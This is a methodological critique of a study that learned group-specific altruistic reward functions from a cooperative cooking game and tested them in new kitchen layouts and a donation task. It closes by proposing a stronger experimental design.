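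The researchers chose 18 numbers as the network's input. Fourteen describe where the chef is standing or facing, including four that mark positions on the shortest path to the stove. The other four indicate whether the chef has an onion, whether the other chef has one, whether one is on the bridge, and whether the pot contains onions. With so many numbers about position, the network could learn to reward certain spots on the floor. Testing it on a new layout should reveal this kind of memorisation.

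The value placed on the other chef's having an onion also rests on strange evidence, because the traces leave out the handover that this feature is supposed to capture. A trace ends when the participant lets go of the onion, and the other chef can pick it up only after that. Within a trace, the feature can therefore record only onions that the other chef fetched alone or received earlier. Its learned value was higher for Latino participants, which fits their greater generosity, but the same gap in the traces weakens that result as evidence.

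### The Sharing Ratio

To compare the learned rewards, Oliveira and colleagues devised the Sharing Ratio:

Sharing Ratio = (average reward along a sharing path) / (average reward along a cooking path)

The average reward along a path is

(norm(r₁) + norm(r₂) + … + norm(rₙ)) / n

where n is the number of steps, r₁ to rₙ are the learned rewards at each step, and "norm" rescales rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A path with an average of 0.4 for sharing and 0.8 for cooking would give a ratio of 0.5. The ratio was highest for the fully altruistic agent, followed by the Latino, White and non-altruistic agents.

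This order is reassuring, but the ratio is calculated from the same learned reward it is meant to evaluate, and it does not measure how often an agent shares. A University of Washington press release reported that the agent trained on Latino data "gave away more onions" when playing. The paper shows example paths for the agents but does not report how many onions they gave away.

Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour can also have different ratios. Suppose cooking takes two steps with rewards of 0 and 1, and sharing takes two steps with rewards of 0 and 0.5. The rewards already run from 0 to 1, so the averages are 0.5 for cooking and 0.25 for sharing, and the ratio is 0.5.

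If the cooking rewards change to 2 and −1, cooking still earns 1 in total and sharing still earns 0.5, so a player who doesn't discount later rewards has no reason to act differently. If the rescaling uses the lowest and highest rewards on the two paths, −1 becomes 0 and 2 becomes 1. The average for cooking is still 0.5, but the average for sharing rises to 0.42 and the ratio to 0.83. This change in rewards is another case of potential shaping, and the Sharing Ratio does not cancel it out as the distances in the section on testing do. A difference in the ratio between two groups is therefore weak evidence that their values differ.

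### Six new kitchens

In the first transfer test, the researchers moved the players, onion stores and counters to make six new layouts. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in the sixth. The researchers applied the original rewards without further training and calculated the Sharing Ratio in each layout. The Latino reward had the higher ratio in all six, and both rewards had fairly high ratios in the layouts where sharing took fewer steps.

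Six results out of six are weaker evidence here than six independent tests would be, because every comparison used the same two rewards. If one of them gives more weight to the features connected with sharing, it is likely to come out ahead in any kitchen.

The ratio is also a poor way to study the effect of distance. It divides by the number of steps, so a 12-step sharing trip scores the same as a four-step trip with the same average reward per step. A person deciding whether to help would care about the extra eight steps because they take time away from their own soup.

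Most importantly, no participants played the new layouts, so we do not know whether people would share more when the trip is short, by how much, or whether the Latino participants would still share more than the White ones. The test shows only that the order of the two groups stayed the same within the model when the layout changed, not that the model predicted anybody's behaviour.

### Keep or Donate

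The second test, "Keep or Donate", did not involve cooking. An AI agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, the AI agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit. Each agent has expenses of 1 unit at 80% of steps and 2 units at the rest. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, chosen at random, the AI agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the other agent receives 2. On average, the AI agent earns 1.25 units per step and has expenses of 1.2, so it has little to spare. The other agent has the same expenses but earns only 0.25 per step, so it soon runs out of money.

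A reward about onions can't be applied directly here, so the researchers translated it by hand. They changed "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". They kept the learned values for these two features and added a penalty of 1 whenever the AI agent's balance falls to zero. The agent then learned when to donate through Q-learning.

The table shows the values used. The last column is a rough calculation of how much risk each agent should accept. If a donation keeps the other agent in money for one more step, it is worth the value in the second column. If it leaves the AI agent with nothing for one step, the AI agent loses 2, which is the missed reward of 1 plus the penalty of 1.

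| Agent | Value of the other agent having money | Value of having money itself | Highest acceptable risk of one step with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| White | 0.08 | 1 | 4% |
| Latino | 0.27 | 1 | 13.5% |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Over 100 episodes, the agent with the Latino reward donated more often than the one with the White reward. Both tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. The results held when the researchers doubled the length of the episodes or changed the odds of the larger expense.

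It would have been very surprising if they hadn't. Let A be everything an agent gains from its own balance, including penalties, and B the time for which the other agent has money, both discounted in the same way. The White agent chooses the plan that makes A + 0.08B as large as possible, and the Latino agent does the same for A + 0.27B. Since each agent prefers its own plan to the other's,

A(White) + 0.08·B(White) ≥ A(Latino) + 0.08·B(Latino)

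A(Latino) + 0.27·B(Latino) ≥ A(White) + 0.27·B(White)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives 0.19 × (B(Latino) − B(White)) ≥ 0. Whatever the salaries and expenses, an agent that plans well with the larger value will therefore keep the other agent from running out of money for at least as long as one with the smaller value, and it can only do this by donating. The researchers largely determined the order of the results when they copied 0.27 into one agent and 0.08 into the other.

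The data did not determine how to translate between the two tasks, so the researchers had to choose. An onion in the pot is on its way to becoming a soup, so "agent has onion" would have been a more literal match for "I have the resource". They could also have used the value of an onion on the bridge. A neural network doesn't have one fixed value per feature, because the effect of one input can depend on the others, and the paper does not explain how the researchers reduced the network to single numbers such as 0.08 and 0.27. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they linked the two tasks by hand and that hand-made features can introduce bias.

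A clone could have passed the same test with similar help. Someone could translate "leave an onion" into "donate a unit" and have each clone donate at its group's rate of sharing. The Latino clone would then donate more than the White clone. Unlike the agents with learned rewards, neither clone would adjust its donations to the two balances, but without human data we can't tell whether that adjustment improves the predictions.

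### What the study supports

Using features is sound in principle, because a reward based on them should carry over to situations where a copied action cannot. Oliveira and colleagues add that people can inspect the features to see what an AI system has learned. But both advantages depend on having the right features with the right values, and this study did not test the features or their values against human choices in a new situation.

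It also did not compare the learned rewards with a behavioural clone, a selfish chef or a reward trained on shuffled group labels. It does not report whether retraining from a different random start gives similar values. The error bars in the donation results come from repeated episodes with the same learned values, so they don't show how those values might vary with a different random start or different participants. For comparison, Villin and Dimitrakakis repeated their simulated kitchen experiment with five random seeds.

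Another weakness is that participants received a flat $2 for about ten minutes. The researchers suggest that the lack of monetary incentives may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. It is also unclear what participants thought the points were for. Joseph (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a University of Washington article about the project, describes the two chefs as competing for points, whereas the paper describes separate scores and a "cooperation bridge". A participant who wants to beat the other chef has a reason not to share, even if they are generally altruistic. The study did not ask participants about their beliefs or intentions, which Oliveira and colleagues list as a limitation.

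The researchers also acknowledge most of the other limits. They studied two groups and one kind of helping, in a simple game with a clear generous option, and they don't know how much data an AI system would need to adapt to a new group. They call for a test of whether Latino and White people really differ in the donation task, and say that if people's choices contradict the agents', the AI is "culturally misaligned". They also cite a study by Cronk in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, so one game may capture only part of what a group values.

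The published title is more modest than the preprint's. The preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), referred in its title to "implicit learning of human value systems", while the final version refers to "altruistic cultural values", and its abstract describes the results as a proof of concept. Andrew Meltzoff, one of the researchers, uses the same phrase in Joseph's article. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, goes further in the University of Washington release, saying the team thinks the results would scale with more, and more varied, data. That may be true, but the study did not vary the amount of data to test this.

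In this study, two groups shared at different rates, the method learned rewards that reflected the difference, and the difference remained when the researchers used those rewards in new simulations. This is a useful example of how a transfer test could be set up, but it is not yet evidence that either group's values transfer.

### A stronger experiment

Some checks need no new participants, because the researchers have published their code and data. They could fit the reward to some people's first rounds and use it to predict the third rounds of other people who had received no help. They could also shuffle the labels "Latino" and "White" among participants a few hundred times, retrain after each shuffle, and count how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one (0.08 versus 0.27).

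A new experiment should have the same people play the original kitchen, several new layouts and a donation task. Each soup should earn real money, and the earnings of the disadvantaged chef should go to another participant, so that sharing costs the giver money and benefits a real person. The groups should have similar proportions of men and women.

The layouts should vary the length of the sharing trip. The other chef should collect onions from the bridge in some rounds and visibly walk past them in others. Once players see the other chef ignoring the onions, only those who simply like putting onions on the bridge should carry on. The researchers should also record whole rounds, so that the data include the moment when the other chef picks up a shared onion.

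For the donation task, a series of simple choices would be better than 100 steps of budgeting, because participants who plan badly could look selfish. One model is *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, which varied the price of giving in dictator games with a large and diverse sample and estimated a separate utility function for each person. *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016* (Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues, 2025) also measured each person's preferences and found that Americans differ both in how they weigh themselves against others and in how they weigh equality against efficiency. Individual estimates would show whether the people who shared onions are the ones who give money, which comparing two group averages cannot show.

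The sample would have to be larger. The groups differed by about 0.42 standard deviations in the cooking game. If people's generosity in the two tasks correlates at 0.5, and the groups differ in the donation task only because of what the tasks have in common, the difference there would be about 0.21 standard deviations. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 360 people in each group.

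Before anyone plays the new games, the researchers should publish the translation from onions to money and the predicted rate of giving for each group, layout and price. They should retrain every reward on many resamples of the participants to put a margin of error on those predictions. They should also give a clone the same hand-made translation. The learned reward would pass if it predicted how much people gave, and how that changed with the price, more accurately than both the clone and a single reward fitted to everyone. If it only predicted correctly which group gave more, the researchers would have learned little more than they could from the first-round averages.
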